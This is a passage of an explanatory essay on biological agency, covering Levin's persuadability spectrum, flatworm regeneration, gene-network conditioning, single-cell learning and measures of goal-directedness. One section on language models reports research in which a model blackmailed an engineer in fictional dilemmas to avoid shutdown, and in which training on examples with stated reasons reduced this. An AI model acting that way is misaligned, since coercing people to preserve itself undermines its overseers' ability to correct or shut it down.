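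A built-in response to stress would produce this convergence, but so would an effective search if there are only one or two good solutions to find. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because measuring gene activity kills the worm. Nobody has tracked gene activity in a single worm from its first contact with barium to its new head, so the data show the worms' final gene activity but not how they reached it. Kapsetaki and colleagues also collected only fully regrown worms, and some of the others had died, so the results would not include any cells that searched and failed.

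A possible middle position is that flatworm cells may adjust their ion channels when they become too active, as some nerve cells are known to do. Each cell could then correct its own overexcitement until it was back in its normal range, and the worm would have solved a new problem with a very old kind of feedback. This would be goal-directed in the 1940s sense, and would place the cells closer to the thermostat than to the dog.

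### Conditioning a gene network

Work on gene regulatory networks, which are sets of genes that turn one another up or down through their products, tests training more directly. In the simplest models, each gene is either on or off and has a rule that determines whether it will be on at the next step.

Pavlov's dogs salivated when they got food but not when they heard a neutral sound, such as a bell. After he had presented the sound together with food often enough, they salivated at the sound alone. To try the same thing on a model network, a researcher picks a response gene, a "food" gene that switches the response on, and a "bell" gene that doesn't. The procedure then has three steps:

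1. Switch on the bell gene alone and check that the response stays off.
2. Switch on the food and bell genes together, then release both.
3. Switch on the bell gene alone again. If the response now comes on, the network has an associative memory.

An invented network with four genes is enough to show how this can happen. Call them F (food), B (bell), M (memory) and R (response), and let the researcher set F and B. The other two follow these rules:

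- M will be on if M is already on, or if F and B are both on.
- R will be on if F is on, or if B and M are both on.

| What the researcher switches on | M afterwards | R afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bell alone | Off | Off |
| Food alone | Off | On |
| Food and bell together | On | On |
| Neither | On | Off |
| Bell alone | On | On |

The bell has no effect in the first row and triggers the response in the last. The rules are the same throughout, but the state of the network has changed because M keeps itself on once switched on. Neuroscientists think that conditioning a dog, by contrast, changes the strength of connections in its brain. M will also stay on forever, whereas a dog stops salivating if the bell keeps ringing without food.

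In *Gene Regulatory Networks Exhibit Several Kinds of Memory* (2021), Biswas, Manicka and colleagues searched for effects like this in published models of real networks from many organisms. They found several types of memory, including the Pavlovian type, and more memory overall in vertebrate networks than in invertebrate ones. They took their comparison with random networks as evidence that natural selection has favoured memory. A 2022 follow-up, *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, replaced the on-off genes with equations for continuously changing amounts and extended the search to networks of proteins and metabolism. Most of the memories lasted a long time and survived random noise, and some grew stronger when tested.

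In *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) found that causal emergence rose after conditioning. Causal emergence is, roughly, how much the state of the whole system helps predict its future beyond what the parts taken separately can. Levin's group sees this increase as a sign that training makes a network more of a unified agent. But a network could become more integrated without acquiring a goal, so the result is better evidence for unity than for agency.

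All three papers report simulations, and none reports conditioning a living cell. A model that leaves out something important can have a memory that the real cell lacks. The researchers also knew every rule in every network, and they found the memories by having a computer try large numbers of combinations. A pigeon trainer, by contrast, can ignore the neurons, which is the whole advantage of training.

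A test in living patients could use a drug that works well but has bad side effects. A doctor would give the drug together with a harmless substance, and later give the harmless substance alone, hoping that the patient's cells now respond to it as they did to the drug. The follow-up also simulated ways of breaking drug resistance by treating it as habituation. If either method worked in patients, doctors would have used animal training methods to get a result that nobody had obtained by targeting one molecule at a time.

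Cells sometimes respond to one event as a warning of another. When *E. coli* enters an animal's gut, the temperature rises and oxygen then tends to fall. The bacterium links the two, which *Structural determinants of soft memory in recurrent biological networks* (2025) describes as associative learning. But experiments by Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), reported in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, suggest that the link evolved by natural selection, so an individual bacterium can inherit it without learning anything. When they grew bacteria in conditions where the usual pairing no longer held, the link weakened over generations.

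### Can anyone train a single cell?

Levin told Deacon that people can train even a paramecium, and biologists have been arguing about claims like this for more than a century. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, a 2021 review, begins its history with a dispute between Jacques Loeb and Herbert Spencer Jennings. Loeb held that single-celled creatures are driven by *tropisms*, automatic movements towards or away from a stimulus that is stronger on one side, such as light. Jennings looked for mechanisms inside the organism that larger animals might share in a more elaborate form. He found that *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped pond creature, doesn't always react the same way to the same irritation. It may first bend away, then reverse the beating of its hairs, then contract, and finally let go and swim off.

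The prevailing view later became that single cells can habituate but can't learn to associate one thing with another. There is good evidence for habituation. In *Habituation in Non-Neural Organisms*, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) made the slime mould *Physarum*, a single giant cell, cross a bridge containing quinine or caffeine to reach its food. Both substances are unpleasant to the mould but harmless at the doses used. It crossed slowly at first, but after several days it crossed about as fast as it would a plain bridge. Moulds used to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, so they hadn't simply become tired or numb. After two days without the substance, the reluctance came back.

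Unlike the barium study, this meets the test. The experimenters changed a single cell's behavior by giving it experience, without needing to understand its chemistry. This is a modest kind of training, with no reward for doing the right thing, but it is further along the spectrum than rewiring.

It is much more doubtful that single cells can learn associations. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria, which paramecia eat, into a dish of them. When she later lowered a clean wire, these paramecia gathered on it, while others that had been exposed only to a clean wire did not. Her critics thought bacteria had come off the coated wire and stayed in the water around it, so the paramecia were just gathering where the food was. The 2021 review argues that biologists dismissed Gelber's work too readily and should look at it again. Another 2021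 review, by Loy and colleagues, covers learning in invertebrates, plants and single-celled organisms. It is more cautious, citing failed replications and limits on how simple an organism can be and still learn associations.

Pea plants, which are multicellular but also lack neurons, have produced a similar dispute. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues grew peas in Y-shaped mazes, where the breeze from a fan signalled which arm the light would come from. They reported that after three days of training, the fan alone affected which arm the plants grew into, and that it had no such effect on untrained plants. *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (Markel, 2020) repeated the experiment with more plants, and with scorers who didn't know which training each plant had received, and failed to find the effect. *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*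 (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2020) argued that Markel's protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning.

That may be true, but a training effect that appears only in one laboratory's version of the experiment gives other people very little control, even if it is real. A dog's owner, by contrast, doesn't need an exact protocol to get a dog to associate the lead with a walk.

### Numbers that sort themselves

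The simplest systems that Levin's group has studied in this way are sorting algorithms, short programs that put a list of numbers in order. Computer scientists have analysed them for decades. Normally one central procedure works through the whole list, but in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) made each number move according to its own copy of the rule. They also included defective numbers that didn't carry out the rule.

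Zhang and colleagues see two of their results as competencies that nobody had written into the code. Lists sometimes became less orderly for a while getting around a defective number, and then recovered. And when some of the numbers in a list followed one algorithm and the rest followed another, numbers with the same algorithm tended to cluster together during the sorting.

The first result needs careful handling, because a list can seem to go backwards without any defect. Take the list 2, 4, 1, 3, and measure progress by counting neighbouring pairs in the right order. Two of the three pairs are right (2 before 4, and 1 before 3). Suppose the rule is to swap two neighbours whenever the left one is larger:

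| List | Neighbouring pairs in order, of 3 | Pairs of any kind out of order |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0 |

By the first measure, the list gets worse before it gets better, as if it were giving something up now for a gain later. The second measure counts every pair in the wrong order, neighbouring or not, and by that count the list improves at each step, even though the swaps are the same in both columns. So we can conclude little from a temporary loss of progress alone, and the comparison that matters is between lists with and without defects. If defects cause more detours and the detours help, that is a real fact about the algorithm, but it still follows from the swapping rule.

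The clustering is more surprising, though it may have an ordinary explanation. If one algorithm moves numbers across the list faster than the other, the fast ones could bunch together for a time, as fast runners do in a race, without any goal of staying near others of the same speed. Drivers also produce patterns they don't intend, such as a jam that travels backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards.

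Levin could say that the dull explanation misses the point, since people had studied these algorithms for decades without noticing the clustering. That is a good reason to look at familiar systems in unfamiliar ways, but the study doesn't offer a new way to get a program to do something. A programmer who wants a list sorted differently will still edit the code, which is the same kind of direct modification Levin recommends for a clock.

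### Rewards, threats and reasons for language models

Language models are programs too, but people can talk to them, so methods from the far end of the spectrum are easy to try. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, a report from the Wharton School, tested the popular belief that models do better work if users threaten or tip them. They gave five models 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, 25 times each, with additions such as an offer of a trillion dollars or a threat to kick a puppy. The additions made no meaningful difference overall, but on single questions they raised accuracy by up to 36 percentage points or lowered it by up to 35, and nobody could predict which. Such large and unpredictable effects make the method of little use for control. One story about a mother with cancer raised one model's engineering score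 by nearly 10 points, while a fake email about shutting them down distracted some models, which then didn't answer the question. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and the tasks were exam questions, so the finding may not hold for newer models or other tasks.

Reasons have worked better, though as training material rather than as arguments in a conversation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a model that sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the values behind the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which users faced the dilemmas and the model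 advised them, worked as well as a set 28 times its size that closely resembled the test, and did better on a broader assessment. Similarly, the baker could work out what to do when the delivery time changed because she knew the reason for the early start. But the manager persuaded the baker, whereas the developers changed the numbers inside the model by training it on examples that included the reasons. Examples with explanations also contain more information, so the result shows that reasons are useful in training, but not that the model weighs them as a person would.

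### Prompting an experiment and explaining its result

In *Biological agency: a concept without a research program*, DiFrisco and Gawne argue that talk of agency has contributed nothing of this kind to biology. They criticize the view that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They find this view unsound in theory and see no evidence that it helps experimenters. They think feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all of life risks crediting every organism with a hidden self-awareness.

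The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that anyone who thinks mechanisms can't explain agency has a lot to prove, but complains that DiFrisco and Gawne "tilted at a broad target". The complaint is fair in Levin's case. Jaeger thinks organisms have something that no algorithm can capture, but Levin accepts that a thermostat's goal can be just a feedback loop. DiFrisco and Levin could therefore both accept an explanation of the flatworm in terms of feedback, and would disagree only about whether to call it agency.

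Levin's answer to such critics is that his view led to experiments nobody else had tried. The best support for this is the second cut of the normal-looking flatworms. Someone who thinks the treatment rewrites a memory has a reason to cut these worms again, to find out what they remember, while someone who thinks it damages a mechanism would conclude that they had escaped the damage and see no reason to cut them again. The sorting study and the conditioning of gene networks also came fairly directly from treating the systems as agents.

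However, the idea of using electricity to control a flatworm's body plan is much older than Levin's view. Durant and colleagues quote the biologist T. H. Morgan, who suggested early in the twentieth century that differences in electrical potential might decide which end of a regenerating animal becomes the head. Around 1950 Gordon Marsh and H. W. Beams reversed the polarity of flatworm fragments by applying an electric field, and they needed no theory of agency to think of doing so. Levin can therefore take credit for the second cut, but not for the general idea of electrical control.

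An idea can also lead to a discovery without being part of the explanation. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but the snake doesn't explain why benzene is a ring. Similarly, thinking about memory led Durant and colleagues to cut the normal-looking worms again, but a circuit with two stable states might fully explain the result. If so, DiFrisco and Gawne would be wrong that the idea has no use in research, but could still be right that it explains nothing.

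Levin has a better reply than Kekulé would have had, because crediting a system with memory suggests ways to handle it, while a dream about a snake suggests no way to handle benzene. By Levin's own rule, the claim that a system has memory means only that, and the suggested methods must work better than the alternatives. Habituation meets this test in slime moulds, and the flatworm drugs partly meet it. The paired-drug method would be a much stronger case if it worked in living tissue. Someone who thought of cells only as chemical machinery would have little reason to expect a harmless substance to take over the effect of a powerful drug, and a doctor could use the method without knowing which genes had stored the link.

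## Attempts to measure agency and intelligence

If agency and intelligence come in degrees, it should be possible to measure how much of each a system has. Experiments like those on slime moulds and flatworms mostly show that a system can do a particular thing, but several groups have tried to calculate a number. Chis-Ciure and Levin propose measuring intelligence by comparing a system's search for a solution with a blind search. Other researchers have tried to measure agency, either by testing how well a goal predicts what a system does or by asking whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

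### How much searching does a system save?

In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, described human problem-solving as a search through possible situations. Chis-Ciure and Levin extend this idea to cells. They define a *problem space* by five elements, which they specify for the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls towards food by following a chemical signal, and for the flatworm that regrows a barium-resistant head.

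| Element | Meaning | Amoeba | Flatworm |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | The situations the system can be in, including starting points and goals | About 500 patches of cell surface, any of which may be active | The mix of cell types and the voltages along the body |
| Moves | Steps from one state to another, each with a cost | Pushing out a bulge of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds | Cell divisions, migrations and changes in gene activity |
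| Constraints | Moves that are physically impossible | Bulges that would tear the membrane | Growth that breaks the rules for which end is which |
| Evaluation | How good a state is | Energy spent per distance | How far the body is from its normal proportions |
| Horizon | How many steps ahead the system looks | About 1 | About 22,000 |

Each horizon in the last row is a physical delay divided by a time step, so the flatworm's much larger value doesn't show that it has more foresight than the amoeba. The amoeba's delay is the third of a second that the signal takes to diffuse across the cell, and its time step is about as long. The flatworm's delay is a six-hour phase of the cell cycle, and its time step is one second. With six-hour steps, the flatworm's horizon would also be 1. Neither calculation below uses the horizon.

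Search efficiency, *K*, is

*K* = log₁₀(cost of blind search ÷ cost of the system's own search)

The blind search moves at random through the same problem space, under the same constraints and using the same energy or time per move. A system with a *K* of 0 does no better than the blind search, and each extra point means a tenfold reduction in the energy or time used. If a task splits into independent stages, their *K*s add up. Both worked examples measure time.

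The amoeba's food is 100 micrometres away, or about ten cell lengths. A cell that wanders at random covers a distance *L* in a time of roughly *L*²/*D*, where *D* describes how fast it spreads out. Measurements put *D* at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, which gives about 17,500 seconds, or nearly five hours. A cell that follows the signal takes about 100 seconds. The ratio is 175, so *K* is about 2.2. This result depends on three assumptions:

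- The formula *L*²/*D* is one convention among several. Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that *L*²/2*D* would halve the blind time and lower *K* to about 1.9.
- The guided cell moves at one micrometre a second. If it moved only 3 micrometres every 15 seconds, like the bulges in the table, it would need 500 seconds and *K* would be about 1.5.
- Nothing stands between the cell and the food.

For the flatworm, Chis-Ciure and Levin count ways of changing gene activity. About 2,700 gene transcripts differed in the barium-tolerant heads. They suppose that the worm had to change exactly ten of these, and calculate as follows:

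1. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten items from 2,700.
2. The worm has about 100,000 stem cells, and each tries a new combination every time it divides, about every 30 hours.
3. Trying every combination once would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ years.
4. The worm had a new head in 37 days, which is 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds.
5. The ratio is about 2 × 10²¹, so *K* is about 21.

This calculation assumes that ten changes are needed, that only one combination works, that no cell repeats another's attempt, and that getting nine changes right is no better than getting none right. The two times also aren't directly comparable, because the 37 days include building a head, while the blind search time covers only finding the genes.

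### How the choice of baseline moves K

Chis-Ciure and Levin call 21 a minimum, since they left out many genes and many later steps at which cells control their proteins. Including all 138,026 coding sequences in the worm's catalogue would indeed raise *K* to about 38. But other equally reasonable changes lower it. The number ten, for example, is a supposition, and *K* depends heavily on it:

| Genes that must change, out of 2,700 | *K* |
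|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 21 |
| 20 | 44 |

Every row uses the same worm and the same 37 days. The figure of 2,700 genes may also be too high, since Kapsetaki and colleagues found only 90 genes that changed in barium but not in ordinary regrowth. Choosing ten genes from 90 gives a *K* of about 6.

The assumption about partial success matters even more. Suppose instead that each correct change helps a little by itself, and that the cells keep and spread any change that helps. The 100,000 cells could try all 2,700 single changes in one 30-hour round, with dozens of cells trying each change. Ten rounds would take 12.5 days, which is faster than the worm. Against that baseline, *K* is about −0.5. Keeping whatever helps isn't blind search, but it is a very simple rule, and it would account for all 21 points. A high *K* can therefore mean that the system is clever or that the problem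 is easy for any search that isn't blind.

Similarly, the amoeba's *K* depends on how far away its food is. The blind time grows with the square of the distance and the guided time grows in proportion to the distance, so moving the food ten times further away adds 1 to *K*. The amoeba's score rises from 2.2 to 3.2 even though it follows the signal no more skilfully. It would match the flatworm's 21 if the food were about a tenth of a light year away and the signal could reach that far. At 100 micrometres, 2.2 is the highest possible score for a cell moving at that speed, because the calculation already assumes that it goes straight to the food.

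The difference between 21 and 2 therefore doesn't make the worm's cells 10¹⁹ times as intelligent as the amoeba, or even ten times. Chis-Ciure and Levin want to compare amoebas, flatworms and the vertebrate brain on one axis, but they acknowledge that *K* is only as good as its baseline. A random search in a small brain circuit could run through connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of nerve impulses, and each choice would give a different *K*. They rightly consider it a virtue of the measure that people have to state such choices. The comparison is soundest when two systems face exactly the same problem, such as two strains of amoeba crossing the same dish, but then the blind search cancels out and the difference in *K* only shows which strain got there faster.

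### Marbles and proteins

Suppose a marble rolls from the rim of a bowl to the bottom in 100 small steps. If it moved at random, turning back whenever it reached the rim, it would need about 100² = 10,000 steps on average. Its *K* is therefore 2, about the same as the amoeba's.

To calculate *K*, we first have to decide what belongs to the problem and what belongs to the system solving it, and the formula doesn't determine this. If we count gravity as a constraint that the blind search also has to obey, a blind marble would roll downhill too, and *K* would be 0. But we could equally count the amoeba's inherited chemistry as a constraint on how it moves.

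Proteins score even higher. *Levinthal's Paradox* explains Cyrus Levinthal's point from the late 1960s that many proteins would need longer than the age of the universe to find their folded shape by trying shapes at random, yet real proteins fold in milliseconds to seconds. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so *K* is more than 17 for a protein that folds in one second and more than 20 for one that folds in a millisecond. Proteins fold this fast partly because evolution did much of the searching. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* notes that the proteins in living things are a small, highly regular selection, left after billions of years of search. *K* is calculated only from the folding times, so the benefit of that earlier search counts as the protein's own efficiency. The same may be true of the flatworm if its ancestors evolved a general response to overexcited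 cells.

If *K* measured intelligence, a gradualist would have to accept that a marble is as intelligent as an amoeba and that many proteins are nearly as intelligent as a flatworm. Hardly anyone who works with these systems would recognise that order. Levin already grants a bowling ball a minimal goal, so he might accept a minimal score for a marble, but the marble's score equals the amoeba's.

Chis-Ciure and Levin define intelligence as reaching a goal despite unforeseen obstacles, following William James, who wrote of a fixed goal and variable means. A low ridge across the bowl would stop the marble for good, but the amoeba may crawl around a ridge in its path. Averaging the time each takes over many obstacle courses would therefore distinguish the two, which a single course without obstacles can't do.

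### Does a goal predict what the system does?

Dennett's intentional stance suggests a different kind of measure. If it pays to treat something as an agent when doing so predicts its behaviour, one can calculate how well the prediction works. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, did this for a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They compared two kinds of description:

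- A *device* follows a table that gives its next move from what is in front of it and which way it last moved.
- An *agent* wants to reach one of the balloons and usually makes the best move towards it.

Starting with even odds, they used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each description from the triangle's path. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to one that it was an agent. When it took a clumsy 66-step route to the blue balloon, though 36 steps would have been enough, the odds were still nearly 100,000 to one that it was an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach.

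The verdict also depends on which agents the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The observer favoured the device description when it considered only agents with fixed goals, but strongly favoured the agent description once Orseau and colleagues allowed an occasional change of goal.

This method yields the probability that a system is an agent. When the triangle moved at random, the calculation gave a 92% probability that it was a device, but the remaining 8% doesn't measure how much agency it had. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat "on the knife edge" between device and agent because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple descriptions of it.

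MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a score that does come in degrees. It compares how well two predictions fit a system's choices. One treats the system as pursuing a certain goal with whatever level of skill fits best, and the other is a pure guess. The score is

average log-probability of the actual choices, given the goal − log-probability of a pure guess

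with natural logarithms. For a thermostat, suppose that the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and that the thermostat can turn the boiler on or off.

1. A pure guess gives each choice a probability of ½, and ln ½ is −0.69.
2. If the thermostat never makes a mistake, the goal predicts every choice with certainty, and ln 1 is 0.
3. The score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

If the thermostat is wrong one time in five, the best goal-based prediction gives the right choice a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the score falls to 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues get the same two figures for a mouse that can go left or right and finds cheese on one side, so a perfect thermostat scores the same as a perfect mouse.

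The tie makes sense if the score measures *evidence* of pursuing a goal, which is how MacDermott and colleagues interpret it. One choice between two options can't provide much evidence. But the scores of separate choices add up, so a thermostat that makes a thousand correct choices scores about 690, far more than a mouse that chooses once. The score is lower when a goal is easier to reach. On a small grid with a cliff, a program that always played as well as possible scored 37.8 for reaching a single square and 18.9 for reaching a much larger area. Reaching the larger area was weaker evidence that the program was trying to, because there were more ways to succeed.

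Even then, someone has to choose the goal. A clock with perfectly regular hands would get the top score for the "goal" of moving its hands exactly as it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over outcomes and leaving out the system's own actions. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that there is a deeper problem, because the same behavior can fit several goals. A mouse going after cheese might want cheese in general, that particular piece, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that a score measures how well a model fits a system and can't reveal an objective goal.

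Experiments can answer some of these questions, though. To find out whether a thermostat works towards a certain room temperature or a certain sensor reading, an experimenter can hold a warm hand around the sensor in a cold room. The boiler will switch off while the room is still cold, which shows that the thermostat works towards the sensor reading. They could likewise swap one piece of cheese for another. No set of experiments will rule out every finer description of the goal, but the same is true of most things that scientists measure.

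Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the score assumes one decision-maker in surroundings that don't respond strategically, and this objection is harder to answer. In their example, two mice share the grid and watch each other, so each has to consider what the other expects it to do. The calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. People trying to persuade each other are in the same position, so the score is hardest to calculate at the end of the spectrum where Levin thinks each side can persuade the other.

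### What if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a ...". They argue that observing what a system does isn't enough to identify an agent, and give the example of a stone that happens to fit a pipe perfectly. The stone blocks the water as well as anything designed to do so, but it isn't an agent because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

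They illustrate the test with a mouse on ice. Three times out of four, the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. If the mouse switches to choosing left, it was choosing right *because* that led to cheese.

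The thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on in a cold room, and the room gets colder. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with* the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of a program trained by reward, which generally stops adapting once training ends. This makes explicit that a system's skill may belong largely to whatever produced it, which *K* leaves out for proteins.

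The predictive score doesn't capture the thermostat's failure. With the cooler in place, the thermostat always makes the worst possible choice, and MacDermott and colleagues give a system that does this the same score, 0.69, as one that always makes the best choice. They suggest that a minus sign could mark the difference. But even a negative score would show only that things are going badly, while the swap shows that the thermostat can't do anything about it.

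MacDermott and colleagues point out a problem with Kenton's test (MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers). It depends on someone first labelling some variables as *mechanisms*, the rules by which the world works, and others as ordinary events. The same mouse can pass when the model has those labels and fail when it doesn't. A system can also adapt to some changes and not to others. A dog learns that its food has moved to another room, but may never work out that its owner now buys the food on Thursdays. So although the test's yes-or-no result seems to suit a threshold view, listing the changes each system adapts to would give a profile with many degrees.

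### Can behaviour reveal agency at all?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that behaviour alone can't settle the matter. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, so what people achieve can hide what they are capable of. Systems that perform equally well can also work quite differently inside. And if outward behaviour is the only test, anything that mimics an agent well enough counts as one. They therefore look at how a system processes information, and distinguish three classes:

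- In Class I, the output depends only on the present input, apart from noise and outside adjustments.
- In Class II, the system also has an internal state that carries traces of past inputs, but its rules stay fixed.
- In Class III, the rules themselves change as a result of what the system has done.

Kagan and colleagues hold that agency requires Class III but that Class III isn't enough for it. This is another threshold view, and it should exclude the thermostat. They list on/off thermostats under Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats under Class II, although engineers use both names for the same kind of device. Their simulated thermostat doesn't settle which class is right, because an outside timer flips its switch regardless of the input. A real thermostat typically turns the boiler on at, say, 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5. At 20 degrees the boiler may be on or off, depending on which limit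 the room last reached. That puts the thermostat in Class II by Kagan and colleagues' test for memory, which is whether the same input can go with different outputs depending on the past.

The line between Class II and Class III, like Kenton's labels, depends on what someone decides to call a rule. The Class III example is an electrical component that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity, but the equations for the adjustment never change. If we count the sensitivity as part of the component's state, its rules are fixed and it belongs in Class II.

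The argument from poker is sound, but it doesn't quite show that we need to look inside a system, because dealing more hands would reveal who plays best. Kagan and colleagues similarly feed varying signals into three simulated devices and plot how the outputs respond over time. These tests, like Kenton's swap, still measure behaviour, but they probe it more thoroughly.

Examining a system's internals can also fail to reveal its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks don't store goals in a recognisable form, but the weights fully determine what each network does, so they must contain the information. It would be easier to find out which task a network had learned by testing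 it on some examples from both.

A system's mechanism still matters for predicting what it will do in untested conditions. It could also matter if two systems behaved alike in every possible test but only one had real goals. Measuring persuadability doesn't require knowing which one has them, because the same methods would work equally well on both.

### Does a high score show how to change a system?

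Chis-Ciure and Levin write that claims about a system's cognition are claims about which ways of interacting with it work, but their formula for *K* has no term for whoever interacts with the system. A chess program has an enormous *K* compared with random legal moves, and people change its style of play by editing it. A protein folds very efficiently, and a chemist who wants a different shape changes its sequence. An untrained dog has a *K* of about 0 at sorting coloured blocks, even though training would work on it.

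Goal-based scores are somewhat more useful for deciding how to influence a system, because if a goal predicts what the system does, changing that goal may be an efficient way to change its behavior. But the scores don't show how to change the goal. A thermostat and a mouse can both score 0.69, although only the thermostat's goal can be set with a dial.

Kagan's classes come closer, because training needs a system that experience can change. But when the four-gene network learned to respond to a "bell", its state changed while its rules stayed fixed. That puts it in Class II with the thermostat, even though conditioning works on the network and not on the thermostat.

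Of these measures, Kenton's test comes closest to tracking a method of interaction. If a system changes its behaviour when the consequences change, people can influence it by arranging the consequences, as they do with reward and punishment. The test therefore separates the thermostat from the dog, at the point where Levin's spectrum passes from resetting goals to training, but not the dog from the person, since both pass. Kenton and colleagues mention in passing that a human can learn of a change by being told, whereas their mouse has to learn from repeated trials. The test doesn't measure this difference, which distinguishes Levin's last two waypoints.

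A direct measure of persuadability would compare the effort needed to make the same change in different ways. It could keep the form of *K* but replace the two searches with two interventions, for example the effort of controlling a pigeon's neurons to make it sort videos, divided by the effort of training it to do so. None of these papers calculates such a ratio. It would be easy to calculate for the thermostat, by timing one person who changes the setting with a screwdriver and another who turns the dial.

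## Does the best way to interact depend on the observer's aims?

In *Living Things Are Not Machines*, Levin lists people one should never hire: a surgeon who doesn't treat the body as a machine, a psychotherapist who does, a heating engineer who denies that thermostats have tiny goals, and a bicycle-maker who delights in how unpredictable the bicycles are. Levin thinks that people who call living things machines and people who deny it make the same mistake of assuming that there is a single accurate picture.

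He doesn't conclude that every picture is equally good, since each comes with its own tools and anyone can test how well those tools work. But he also writes that such pictures are "about us and our intentions" as much as about the system. That could mean only that our intentions determine which tool we should use, which hardly anyone would deny, or it could mean that there is no fact about the system for a picture to get right. The example of the surgeon and the therapist fits both readings.

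### One patient, four aims

Suppose a woman who is terrified of spiders sees one while standing at the top of a ladder, falls off and breaks her leg. She needs an operation and then develops a fever. Once home, she decides to do something about her fear of spiders.

| Aim | Best method | Place on Levin's spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Get her consent to surgery | Explain the operation and its risks, and answer her questions | Reasoning |
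| Set the leg | Line up the pieces of bone and screw a plate to them | Rewiring |
| Lower the fever | Give her a drug such as ibuprofen | Resetting a goal |
| Ease the phobia | Bring her closer to spiders in small steps | Training |

The fever works much like a thermostat. A region at the base of the brain keeps the body near a target temperature, and an infection raises the target, say from 37 degrees to 39. The patient shivers until she reaches it. Ibuprofen lowers the target by reducing the chemical signals that raised it, so she sweats and cools down. If the nurses put her in a cold bath instead, her body would resist the cooling by shivering.

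A patient with heatstroke may have the same temperature, but her body's target is still normal and she has taken in more heat than she can lose. The cold bath helps her, but ibuprofen doesn't. The aim is the same for both patients, so the best method differs only because their bodies are in different states.

Arguing about spiders would achieve little, because the woman already agrees that the ones in her house are harmless. A therapist might show her a photograph of a spider, then a spider in a closed jar across the room, then the jar on the table, and wait each time for her fear to subside. This is training, although the therapist also needs reasons to persuade her to try it.

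Consent is a slightly different case. A sedative might get her signature on the form sooner, but the signature wouldn't count as consent. Reasons are therefore the best method partly because of what the word means, and not only because of what experiments would show about her. (Whether a doctor may use a method just because it works is a separate question.)

So we can't say which method works best on this woman until we know more. The best method is a function of three things:

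best method = *f*(system, observer, aim)

A change in any of the three can produce what looks like a disagreement about her:

- **Aim.** A sedative may be the best way to get her through one night in a cabin full of spiders, while gradual exposure is better if she wants to lose the fear for years.
- **Observer.** The neighbour who finds her under the ladder can't operate on a leg. The best he can do is keep it still and phone for an ambulance.
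- **System.** The surgeon works on a leg and the therapist works on a person, so they are considering different units.

Levin's placing rule compares the control a method gives with the effort and knowledge it takes. It yields a place on the spectrum for each combination of the three, but not a single place for the woman. We would need a further rule to combine her four results, and the results don't determine whether to take the highest, the lowest or the most common.

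### Different parts, or one part with two uses?

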